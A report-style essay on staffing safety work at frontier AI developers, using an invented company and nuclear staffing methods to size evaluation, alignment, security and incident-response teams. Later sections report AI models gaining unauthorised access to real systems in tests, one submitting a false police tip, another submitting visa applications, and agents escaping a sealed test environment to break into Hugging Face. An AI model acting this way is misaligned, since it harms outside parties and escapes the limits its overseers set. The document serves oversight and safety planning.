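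Alignment research is the role most open to dispute. Universities and independent groups do valuable alignment research, and a developer could use their results without employing its own researchers. But someone has to test whether a method that worked on a published model also works on the company's next one. That requires access to the unreleased model and knowledge of how the company trained it, both of which developers are reluctant to share.

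### How published lists compare

Most of the roles that developers name in their frameworks involve making or reviewing decisions. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards and advises the company's leaders. They gave the same score to G42, an Emirati developer, for a governance board of four named officers. The highest score for making designated senior executives responsible for particular risks was Microsoft's 75%. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and only Anthropic scored well, for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Seven of the 12 developers scored 0% for internal audit.

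A company that scored zero in this assessment may still have the role, because Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks, not their practices. The frameworks also date from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic has since rewritten its own.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 keeps the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". This comes close to the executive ownership in the draft list. The policy also describes plans for red-teaming, threat intelligence and systematic assessments of alignment, but its governance section names no role for the people who would do that work. Anthropic could lose half its red-teamers and still have every post named in that section filled. ONR tells nuclear licensees to avoid this kind of list, which is drawn up by rank.

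Researchers have proposed fuller structures. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, adapts a model that banks and many other companies use to divide up responsibility for risk:

- **First line:** the managers who run research and products, and who must manage the risks these create.
- **Second line:** risk, legal and compliance staff, who support those managers and challenge them.
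- **Third line:** internal auditors, who check everybody else's work and report to the board.

Campos and colleagues propose a similar structure with more roles. Each risk has a senior manager who owns it. A chief risk officer runs the risk-management process but owns no risks, so the person giving advice is not also under pressure to meet a deadline. A central team supports the chief risk officer, a board committee oversees senior management, and internal and external auditors test whether the system works.

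Like the draft list, both proposals require a senior person to answer for safety and somebody else to be able to challenge the decisions. The scoring by Stelling and colleagues favours the same structure, but it is not independent support because they took their criteria from Campos and colleagues, and several people worked on both papers.

The proposals also show two gaps in the draft. It puts one executive in charge of all safety resources, with no separate owner for each major danger, so that executive would have to deal with a shortage of biological evaluators alongside everything else. It also has no internal auditor. The independent reviewer challenges particular decisions, such as whether a model is ready for release, while an auditor would check whether the reviews take place and whether anybody acts on them. Larkfield would do well to add both roles.

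The two structures cover technical roles less well. Campos and colleagues say that red-teamers need suitable expertise, enough time and access to the model, but they do not require companies to keep red-teaming posts filled. Schuett advises against giving technical safety teams the job of challenging managers, because such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. Evaluators and alignment researchers therefore have no clear place in the scheme, even though everyone else in it depends on their findings.

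It is also uncertain how well the three lines model works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The better evidence concerns internal audit alone, and some of it is weak. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but those perceptions may not reflect the actual change in risk.

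Critics of the model have found that risk staff often lack the expertise to challenge the people they oversee, and may see only what those people choose to show them. Both problems would probably be worse at a frontier developer, where a compliance officer would struggle to tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one. The independent reviewer in the draft list therefore needs technical skill as well as a separate manager.

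### Hard cases

The inclusion test gives a quick answer for an evaluator or a caterer. Other jobs at Larkfield are more difficult.

Pretraining engineers work on the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Cutting the team that speeds up training would not make any of Larkfield's safety claims false, even though a literal reading of the nuclear test would include the whole pretraining team. Under that reading, they would be included because their work makes models more capable and therefore potentially more dangerous, just as control-room operators are on the nuclear baseline because they run the hazardous plant.

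One post can include several roles. The same engineer may also remove dangerous biology papers from the training text, or tell the evaluators when a training run reaches the size at which they must test the model. Only those two roles go on the list, not the whole post. A careless or malicious engineer could still do harm in the rest of the job, but Larkfield would deal with that through access rules and code review.

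A product team that trains a customer-service model to refuse harmful requests is doing safety work, whatever the team is called, so its role belongs on the list, but it is hard to count. The Forum subtracts the time a person spends on other duties from their availability for safety work. If the team spends a fifth of its time on refusals, Larkfield can count no more than a fifth of its hours. Even that time could be lost without anybody leaving if a manager gave the team a new feature to build.

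Larkfield's misuse investigators can review only what the system has recorded, so they depend on the infrastructure engineer who keeps the logs running, even though that engineer may never have thought of the job as safety work. The Forum's sample baseline includes record keeping as direct support. The role is likely to become more important. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by people or models, which would be impossible if the logging failed.

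One possible test for whether a role belongs on the list is whether anybody would notice if the work failed. This test would include the log engineer but not the electrician who powers the servers. A power failure is obvious because the models stop. If logging fails, the models keep serving customers and everything looks normal, so the company depends on somebody whose job is to check.

Contractors belong on the list if they are embedded, meaning they do continuing work under the company's training, procedures and supervision. ONR allows them to form part of a licensee's core safety capability, as long as the baseline shows which roles they hold. If Larkfield uses agency staff to review flagged conversations every day, it should list them and mark them as contractors, because it could lose them all when a contract ends. If it hires a firm for three weeks to attack its safeguards, it should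 list the person at Larkfield who sets the task and judges the result, but not the firm. A licensee must review the change when it replaces an employee with a contractor, but usually not when it replaces one qualified employee with another.

The hardest case is a researcher whose work may produce useful results in five years, such as a way to identify a model's aims from its internal workings. None of Larkfield's current claims depend on this research. The Forum's sample list includes research and development that supports "existing" safety capability, which suggests leaving this researcher off the list.

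The argument for including long-term safety research is that claims about future models may depend on research that nobody has finished. Stelling and colleagues found that developers' plans for preventing a loss of control over advanced models mostly describe open research directions. A company that cut this research would see no effect until it needed the results, and hiring could not then make up for five years of lost work. ONR also expects licensees to plan their medium-term and long-term staffing, so a baseline can cover future needs.

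Larkfield could set aside a separate part of its baseline for long-term research and record the future claim that each project should support. The research on reading a model's aims might support a claim that a much more capable model could safely run the company's experiments. This rule would leave some valuable research unprotected, because nobody can yet say where it will lead. But without it, managers could describe almost any research as safety work, and an auditor would have no grounds to object when they replaced one project with another.

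## How many alignment and evaluation staff are enough

A company can work out how many evaluators it needs from their workload, because testing a model ends once the team has run its tests, investigated odd results and written a report. Alignment research has no such end point, so the company needs another way to decide how many alignment researchers to employ.

### Working out the size of an evaluation team

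The number of staff needed depends on how much work a release takes, how long the company allows for it, and how much of each person's time is available. British nuclear operators call this available share the utilisation factor. It accounts for leave, training and sickness, and the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum also subtracts time spent managing other people.

Larkfield, whose figures are all invented, uses a factor of 0.7, which leaves each evaluator 36.4 of 52 weeks a year for testing. Each release needs 180 person-weeks of testing (one person working for one week), so four releases a year need 720. Dividing 720 by 36.4 gives an average of about 20 evaluators.

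Twenty people would be enough only if the work arrived evenly. They would take almost 13 weeks to test one model, so they would have to start on each model as soon as they finished the last. Suppose Larkfield allows ten weeks for testing before a launch. One person can do seven weeks' work in that time, so a single release needs 26 people (180 ÷ 7, rounded up). If two models are ready at the same time, the work doubles to 360 person-weeks and the team needs 52 people.

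Evaluators cannot all do each other's jobs, so Larkfield does the sum separately for each group:

| Group | Person-weeks per release | People for one release in ten weeks | People for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical tests | 42 | 6 | 12 |
| Cyber tests | 42 | 6 | 12 |
| Tests of autonomous behaviour | 35 | 5 | 10 |
| Search for unlisted dangers | 20 | 3 | 6 |
| Test software | 34 | 5 | 10 |
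| Coordination and reports | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 180 | 26 | 52 |

In the ten weeks before a double launch, a team of 20 could do only 140 of the 360 person-weeks of planned testing. Each model would get less than two fifths of its share, even though the annual figures would show a fully staffed team. The number of evaluators Larkfield needs therefore depends on its busiest period.

Larkfield could employ 26 evaluators instead of 52 if it never tested two models at once. But it would have to promise not to schedule launches that overlap, and that promise would come under pressure as soon as a rival announced a new model. The baseline would have to record that the figure of 26 depends on this promise, so that a decision to launch two models together counted as a change that somebody had to justify.

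If Larkfield employs 52, release testing takes up only 38% of their available time over the year. The rest is useful for building new tests and repairing old ones, but a manager might well propose cutting the team to 40 because of that percentage.

The utilisation factor is easy to manipulate. Larkfield could raise it to 0.85 by cancelling leave and training for ten weeks, and so get through a double launch with 43 people. That might be reasonable once a year, but if it became routine, it would show up as overtime and missed training, which the Forum suggests tracking as signs of strain. ONR expects licensees to keep checking whether staffing is sufficient even after they have applied a factor. The factor should be lower for evaluators with other duties, such as shifts on a round-the-clock incident rota.

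The 180 person-weeks is the least certain figure. Larkfield could take it from timesheets for past releases, but those would measure how long the tests took, not how long adequate tests would have taken. The figure could also go out of date quickly, because METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. If a release came to need 225 person-weeks, the double launch would require 65 people.

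### What developers reveal about their testing

Developers publish system cards for most major models, describing the tests they ran. OpenAI's 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini includes tests for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). One of the hallucination tests, SimpleQA, has 4,000 questions.

The number of tests in a system card is a poor guide to the labour behind them. A computer can put 4,000 short questions to a model with little human help, but people have to write new attacks and work out what surprising results mean. For example, o3 got a perfect score for avoiding unsafe answers on one set of human-written jailbreaks. That is a good result for o3, but the test can't show whether the next model is any safer, so somebody has to write a harder one.

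There is a little evidence about the number of people involved. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update, lists 11 contributors, who evaluated public models for abilities relevant to one kind of risk, the acceleration of AI research. The list does not show how long each person spent on the work.

The time available seems to be shrinking. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in 2026 that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had become much shorter, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever, according to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), a Chinese article about turnover in safety teams. Chen gave no figure for testing time, and faster releases need not mean less testing if teams grow to match, but the teams would have to grow a lot. If Larkfield halved its testing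 period to five weeks, it would need 52 people to test a single release, as many as it would need to test two releases in ten weeks.

Developers do not seem to publish the figure that matters most for the sum, the person-weeks that a release takes.

### How many people they employ

Public figures for safety staff come from outsiders' estimates. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an online forum post, estimates how many people work full-time on technical safety research at each of about 70 organisations. Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (18 March 2026) looks at safety-oriented roles more broadly. *Safety's rounding error*, a commentary on it, gives the column's main numbers.

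| Organisation | Estimated safety staff | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 2025 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 2025 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| Anthropic | 40 | 2025 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| METR | 31 | 2025 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| Apollo Research | 19 | 2025 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
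| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 2025 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| OpenAI | About 200 | March 2026 | *Safety's rounding error* |
| xAI | Two or three | March 2026 | *Safety's rounding error* |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together | About 373 of more than 11,000 staff (3.4%) | March 2026 | *Safety's rounding error* |

These data are very weak. The two figures for OpenAI differ by a factor of 13, and hiring is unlikely to explain much of that. The 2025 estimate leaves out people who work on safety only some of the time. The 2026 count does not define a safety role, so it may combine alignment researchers with content moderators and policy staff.

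The 2025 post bases its count on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and calls the result "an intuitive guess". One reader replied that Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the post's revisions to past years had all been upward, and suggested that the true current numbers might be 50% to 100% higher. Olson calls the 2026 count a rough estimate too. Neither count separates a developer's evaluators from its alignment researchers, so neither can show whether any company has enough of either.

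The figures for outside evaluators are more useful, though approximate. METR and Apollo Research had about 50 people between them in 2025. If Larkfield had no evaluators of its own, it would need slightly more than the entire staff of both to cover a double launch. Contractors can help one developer through a busy period, but they would struggle if several launched at once, as competitors often do.

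Reorganisations make these staff even harder to count. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations in July 2026 as its head of safety left. The Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied this. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. 苗 reports that earlier in the year OpenAI had split up its six-person Mission Alignment team and moved the members to research and product teams.

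An outsider would record each of these as a loss if they counted teams, but as no change if they counted employees. Either count could be wrong about the amount of safety work. A record of roles would be more informative, because an auditor could ask who now does each job that the Preparedness team used to do and how much of their week they spend on it.

### Three rules for alignment research

A developer could size its alignment team by the questions it has to answer before each hold point in a model's development. If Larkfield has eight questions about its next model and assigns three researchers to each, it needs a team of 24. An auditor can check who is working on each question and what they have found. If all three people on one question leave, the auditor can see the gap, even if the company has hired three more researchers elsewhere.

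Larkfield writes the list of questions itself, so it could save three posts by dropping a difficult one. The hardest questions are the most tempting to drop because they take longest and may never produce an answer. The figure of three is also a judgement. There is a better argument for a minimum of two, since a question with only one researcher would have nobody working on it if that person left.

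Another possible rule is that the company must have enough researchers to check the alignment results it relies on, whether those results come from its own staff, a university or an AI agent. The number can be calculated in the same way as for evaluation staff. If the safety case for each model relies on 12 results, and each takes three person-weeks to reproduce, checking two models' results in ten weeks would take 72 person-weeks, or 11 people.

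The amount of checking is likely to grow as AI produces more research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a batch of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. Mathematical results are relatively easy to check, since a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can often verify it. An alignment experiment can be free of errors and still mislead, for example if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

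A team that only checked results would depend on other people for every new idea, and would probably get worse at checking without doing its own research. The checking rule therefore gives only the minimum size for the team.

The simplest rule would set alignment staff at a fixed share of all research staff. Anyone with a staff list could check it, and the team would grow with the company, which neither of the other rules guarantees. But a fixed share doesn't depend on how much work there is. If Larkfield matched the 3.4% in the Bloomberg estimate, 85 of its 2,500 staff would work on safety. Of those, 52 would be evaluators, leaving 33 for alignment research, misuse monitoring and every other safety role, and the percentage gives no way to tell whether 33 is enough. A company could also meet its quota by reclassifying product engineers as alignment staff without changing their work.

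AI agents weaken the rule further, because they let a company do more research without hiring anyone. The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought that help from AI explained most of the increase, though it had no controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. If models improve twice as fast while the number of researchers stays the same, a company that follows a fixed share adds nobody to its alignment team. Alignment researchers can use agents too, but their work may not speed up by the same amount.

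Larkfield would do best to base its staffing on its research questions and treat the number of people needed for checking as a minimum. The same 24 people could do both jobs, provided nobody checked their own results. But before a double launch, checking would take more than 40% of their time, so Larkfield would have to start work on its research questions earlier or hire more people. The share of staff working on alignment and evaluation is more useful as a warning sign. If it fell by a third in a year, an auditor would have good reason to ask why.

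### Weaknesses that a headcount misses

A team can have the right number of people and still be unable to do its job if one of them resigns. Nuclear licensees look for such weaknesses using what they call a vulnerability analysis.

The Forum's example, in which an overstaffed policy team sits alongside an engineer nobody can replace, uses three colours. Red means the company needs to act immediately and has no plan, amber means a plan is under way, and green means the matter is under control. The colour therefore depends on both the weakness and what the company is doing about it. The engineer is red because the company has no plan, while a technician who lacks some of the necessary skills would be amber because the company has a plan to develop those skills.

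Here is the same analysis for Larkfield's evaluators, again with invented figures:

| Group | Baseline | In post | Weakness | Action | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical tests | 12 | 12 | Only one person can judge whether a laboratory method would work | None | Red |
| Cyber tests | 12 | 14 | Half the group has never worked on a release | Training under way | Amber |
| Tests of autonomous behaviour | 10 | 10 | The lead designs the tests and also reviews whether they are adequate | None | Red |
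| Search for unlisted dangers | 6 | 6 | None found | None needed | Green |
| Test software | 10 | 8 | Two vacancies | Recruiting | Amber |
| Coordination and reports | 2 | 2 | One person is about to retire | Successor in training | Amber |
| Total | 52 | 52 | | | |

The totals match exactly, and only one group out of six is in good order.

The biologist is a singleton, the only person with a particular technical skill. A manager does not count as one merely because there is only one such post. The obvious remedy is to train or hire a second person. For skills that are scarce and slow to learn, the Forum notes that a company may choose to keep more people than the workload requires. Some licensees also interview departing experts to record what they know, but a short notice period may not leave enough time. A frontier developer should probably assume it will have little time, because its competitors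 want the same people and can make them an offer at any moment.

The lead of the autonomy group has conflicting roles because they review their own work. Adding staff would not fix this. Larkfield could fix it without hiring anybody by giving the review to someone outside the group.

The two vacancies affect every other group, since they all need working test software. The two extra people in cyber can fill the vacancies only if they have the right skills. A long absence can have the same effect as a vacancy even though the post still looks filled, so ONR expects a formal risk assessment when somebody is away for more than four weeks.

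Short tenure is harder to judge at an AI company. The Forum suggests counting staff who have spent less than a year or two in the organisation or in their role. That would be a minority at a nuclear site but at least half the staff at a developer that has doubled in size in two years, so the count would not be much use as a warning there. Counting the people who have never worked through a full release, as the table does, would be more informative.

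Some licensees repeat the analysis every quarter. Larkfield could do it before each release, when there would still be time to delay the launch if a red entry affected the tests. Its managers would be rating their own teams, and they could turn a red entry amber just by writing a plan. An auditor should check whether the previous plan led to anything, and should still count the biologist's entry as red if it has read "recruiting a second specialist" for four releases in a row.

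### Whether AI agents count as staff

A developer might propose to fill some of these posts with AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI reports that the figure for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, but staff had also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the rise. Results also varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. Larkfield can measure any time agents save its evaluators and subtract it from the 180 person-weeks. Counting an agent as an evaluator is harder to justify, because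 much of an evaluator's job is to judge whether work is good enough. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. Language models also tend to rate their own writing more highly than that of other models. For the same reason, an agent might approve tests because a copy of itself wrote them, and if the model under test were also the same one, it would in effect be assessing itself. For now, developers should count agents as tools that reduce the workload, and add the time people spend checking their output to the estimate of staff time needed.

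## What security and incident response need around the clock

If an evaluator resigns, Larkfield can delay a release until the others finish the tests, but it can't delay an attack or leave a misbehaving AI agent running until Monday. It therefore has to size its security and incident response teams by the hours they cover and how quickly someone can act. Twenty excellent engineers who all work nine to five on weekdays cover only 40 of the 168 hours in a week.

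### The rota sum

Suppose Larkfield wants one person watching its security alerts at all times. That takes 168 hours of work a week. Someone on a 40-hour week with a utilisation factor of 0.7 is available for 28 hours, so Larkfield needs six people (168 ÷ 28).

A team of six has no spare capacity. If one person resigns, the seat is empty for 28 hours a week. The other five could fill the gap by each spending 33.6 hours a week in the seat, a fifth more than before, but the extra time would have to come from their leave and training. They could probably manage that for a month while the company hired a replacement, but not for a year.

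The sum also leaves out any overlap between shifts. With three eight-hour shifts a day and half an hour of overlap at each of the 21 weekly handovers, covering the seat takes 178.5 hours a week and seven people.

### A staffed seat and on-call duty

The person in a staffed seat is awake and watching the alerts, while someone on call can be asleep at home but has to respond within an agreed time.

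On-call duty is much cheaper. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter on how the company keeps its online services running, gives minimum team sizes. Google always has two engineers on call, a primary and a secondary, and lets nobody spend more than 25% of their time on call. A team at one site therefore needs at least eight engineers (2 ÷ 0.25), each on call for one week in four. If two sites share the work, Google recommends at least six engineers at each. That adds four people in total, but two sites in distant time zones can divide the day so that nobody works at night.

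An on-call rotation of eight people, each giving a quarter of their time, takes the equivalent of two full-time jobs, whereas staffing one seat around the clock takes six or seven. But an on-call engineer responds only when paged, while a person in the seat may notice a pattern that nobody thought to write an alert for.

Google's numbers are a reasonable starting point for an AI developer, though Google chose them to keep services running and leave its engineers time for other work. They don't show how quickly someone has to stop a misbehaving agent.

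Larkfield might use both kinds of cover, with these invented figures:

| Job | Cover | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Watching security alerts | One staffed seat | 7 |
| Watching internal AI agents | One staffed seat | 7 |
| Technical response | Two people on call | 8 |
| Leading the response | One person on call | 4 |
| Legal advice and reports to authorities | One person on call | 4 |
| Total | | 30 |

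The 16 people on call have other jobs and spend up to a quarter of their time on this work, so the staff in the table add up to about 18 full-time jobs. With only 18 people, the on-call staff would have to cover far more nights than Google's rule allows.

The two sets of alerts also need separate people watching them at night. Having one person watch both would save on staffing and work on most nights, but not if an internal agent began tampering with the company's security systems, because both sets would then need attention at once.

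### Reporting deadlines

A company can choose most of its response times, but the law sets some. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within set deadlines. The codified text at Counsel Stack, a legal database, has the same deadlines.

EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027 and that registration for large developers has opened. New York amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes, but its main reporting deadline is still much shorter than California's. IRMI, a publisher of risk and insurance guidance, sets out the amended reporting rules.

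The European Union's deadlines in the table come from its code of practice for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

| Rule | Incident | Clock starts when the developer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovers the risk | 24 hours |
| California | Any other critical safety incident | Discovers the incident | 15 days |
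| New York, from 2027 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovers the risk | 24 hours |
| New York, from 2027 | Any other critical safety incident | Determines that it happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Learns that its model was involved | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Learns that its model was involved | 5 days |
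| EU code | Death | Learns that its model was involved | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | Learns that its model was involved | 15 days |

The code's deadlines also apply when a company suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm. The company must then send updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so a company could have to report one serious incident to several authorities while still responding to it.

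The same event can count as an incident under one rule and not another. In California, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident if it causes death, injury, or harm on a catastrophic scale. Under the EU code, the theft can count even if it causes none of these.

The reporting deadlines in the table all run from when the company learns about an incident. None of the rules sets a deadline for noticing one, so a developer with nobody watching at weekends could find a Saturday incident on Monday and still report on time. Under New York's wording, a company that already has the facts can't extend its deadline by putting off a formal decision about the incident, but the rule still depends on somebody having looked at those facts.

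### The first 24 hours

The shortest deadline, 24 hours, applies when people are in imminent danger. Suppose Larkfield's monitoring suggests that a customer is using one of its models to make a biological weapon. Here is how the company might plan the day, again with invented times:

| Task | Who does it | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the alert is real | Person in the seat, on-call responder | 1 |
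| Cut off the customer and save the logs | Incident lead, on-call responders | 3 |
| Work out who is in danger and how soon | Biological threat specialist, misuse investigator | 6 |
| Decide whether the law requires a report | Lawyer, accountable executive | 2 |
| Find the right authority, write a plain account and send it | Lawyer, incident lead | 2 |
| Total | | 14 |

Strictly, the time limit starts only when the company discovers the imminent danger, which would be partway through the third task. But a company that counts from the first alert won't have to argue later about when it discovered the danger.

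The plan leaves ten hours to spare. Larkfield has only one person who can judge whether a laboratory method would work, and if that person is on a long flight, the delay could easily use up those ten hours. Specialists therefore need an on-call rota too. If each is on call one week in four, Larkfield needs four people with this skill, three more than it has.

The last task can also take longer than expected, because neither state law names one agency for these urgent reports. The developer has to find an authority that has jurisdiction and suits the incident, which might be a police force in another state. A list of contacts prepared in advance would save time.

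An incident that disrupted critical infrastructure would also trigger the EU's two-day deadline. The first report under the code must cover seven things, including the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it and what the company is doing in response, but the root cause analysis can come later. The code's recitals, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, warn that the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident. This is another reason for the baseline to include the engineer who keeps the logs running.

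Signatories also promise to match the resources they give incident reporting to the severity of the incident and their model's involvement in it. This is a weak basis for staffing a rota, because a company knows neither until the incident has happened.

### How strong an attacker to plan for

The right size for a security team also depends on who might try to steal the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should withstand. The third level should withstand a group comparable to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to $1 million. The EU code describes the non-government attackers its signatories should plan for in almost the same terms. RAND's fourth level is meant for an attack by about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million. The fifth is meant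 for one by about 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion, which only the most capable states could manage.

These levels describe attackers, so they do not directly determine how many defenders a developer needs. Larkfield would not need 1,000 security staff to reach the fifth level. Much of the protection would come from design, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them.

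Gaps in cover are more dangerous at the higher levels. An opportunist may never notice that Larkfield's security seat is empty for 28 hours a week, but a team of 100 working for a year could learn the pattern and wait for a gap. At the fourth level and above, Larkfield should probably treat an empty seat as a security failure and keep enough people to fill it when somebody is ill. RAND also recommends tests by outside attack teams and programmes to detect insider threats. Both need skilled staff continuously, and those staff can't also be the people in the seat.

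### What Anthropic has said about its security staffing

Developers seem to publish little about the size of their security teams. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the most detailed recent account, describes a company-wide effort that began in early April. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, because its models had become more attractive to well-resourced attackers and it was using AI agents more.

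It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved to security and safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

The 150 engineers show that a developer can find many extra people quickly if its leaders decide to, but not how many people Anthropic needs permanently. Engineers on loan can make lasting improvements, such as shutting down old systems and restricting access, but they can't provide cover every night for years. A baseline would need to count the permanent team separately from the people a company could borrow.

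In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports the company's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, so adding engineers to the same projects would not have fixed the problem.

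Another part of Anthropic's work provides better evidence of a shortage of human attention. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments, the tasks on which its models practise, faster than its systems could vet them, and problems began to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and reviewers sometimes dismissed valid flags as false alarms. In response, Anthropic froze changes to the environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. Incident responders could face the same problem if better tools produced more alerts than they had time to read.

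### Telling a staff shortage from a tool failure

A slow response does not prove that a company has too few people. Larkfield could record when each stage of an incident began and ended, and look at where the time went:

| Interval | What a long delay suggests |
|---|---|
| From the harmful act to the first alert | Weak monitoring, or systems that record too little |
| From the alert to somebody opening it | Too few people on duty, or too many false alarms |
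| From opening the alert to stopping the harm | Missing skills or authority |
| From stopping the harm to telling outsiders | Slow approval, or nobody responsible for telling them |

Hiring for the rota would mainly shorten the second interval. Two incidents from July 2026 show how much this matters.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.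 They complained that nobody had told them for months, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026).

We could blame staffing only if we knew that an alert had been waiting for someone to read it. Anthropic's account of its monitoring suggests that the failure came earlier. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for evaluations in general it ran automated reviews afterward, on only a sample of the records. If it monitored the July task this way, extra staff on duty that night would have had no alert to respond to, and if the sample was, say, 5%, there was a 95% chance that the review would never examine the false tip.

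The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the company's search for cases in which models had reached the open internet. At one minute per transcript, reading all 481 million would take about eight million hours, or a year's work for 5,500 people each reading 28 hours a week. A search on this scale has to be automatic, with people checking what it finds.

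Anthropic's response also consisted mainly of design changes. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for internal evaluations, and Fortune adds that it was changing how it trains its models. A model without web access can't submit a form to the police, so nobody has to watch for that.

Once somebody at Anthropic understood what had happened, telling the police would have taken a single phone call. If weeks passed between that point and 7 October, the likely causes would be slow approval or unclear responsibility, and a larger security team would not have solved either.

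None of the legal deadlines would clearly have applied. The tip involved no injuries and fell far short of California's definition of a critical safety incident. A company that planned its response only around the law would have had no deadline for telling the police.

After another incident, in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, a White House task force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour and correct it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". The task force plans a system to give the government early warning of incidents, but did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Until there is a firm deadline, Larkfield could set its own, such as telling anyone affected outside the company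 within three days, and make one on-call role responsible for meeting it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Also in July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later built simulated tests for its own models using details that OpenAI had published.

OpenAI disclosed the incident much faster than Anthropic disclosed the Philadelphia tip. Anthropic says it began an investigation in July because of OpenAI's disclosure, so OpenAI must have gone public within the month. That suggests OpenAI had people who could investigate and explain a complicated incident fairly quickly. It doesn't show whether OpenAI met the EU code's standard for a serious cybersecurity breach, which is a first report to the authorities within five days.

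The failure before the break-in looks much more like a design failure than a staffing failure. According to Anthropic, OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. More people on shift would not have closed a flaw nobody knew about, though they might have noticed its effects sooner.

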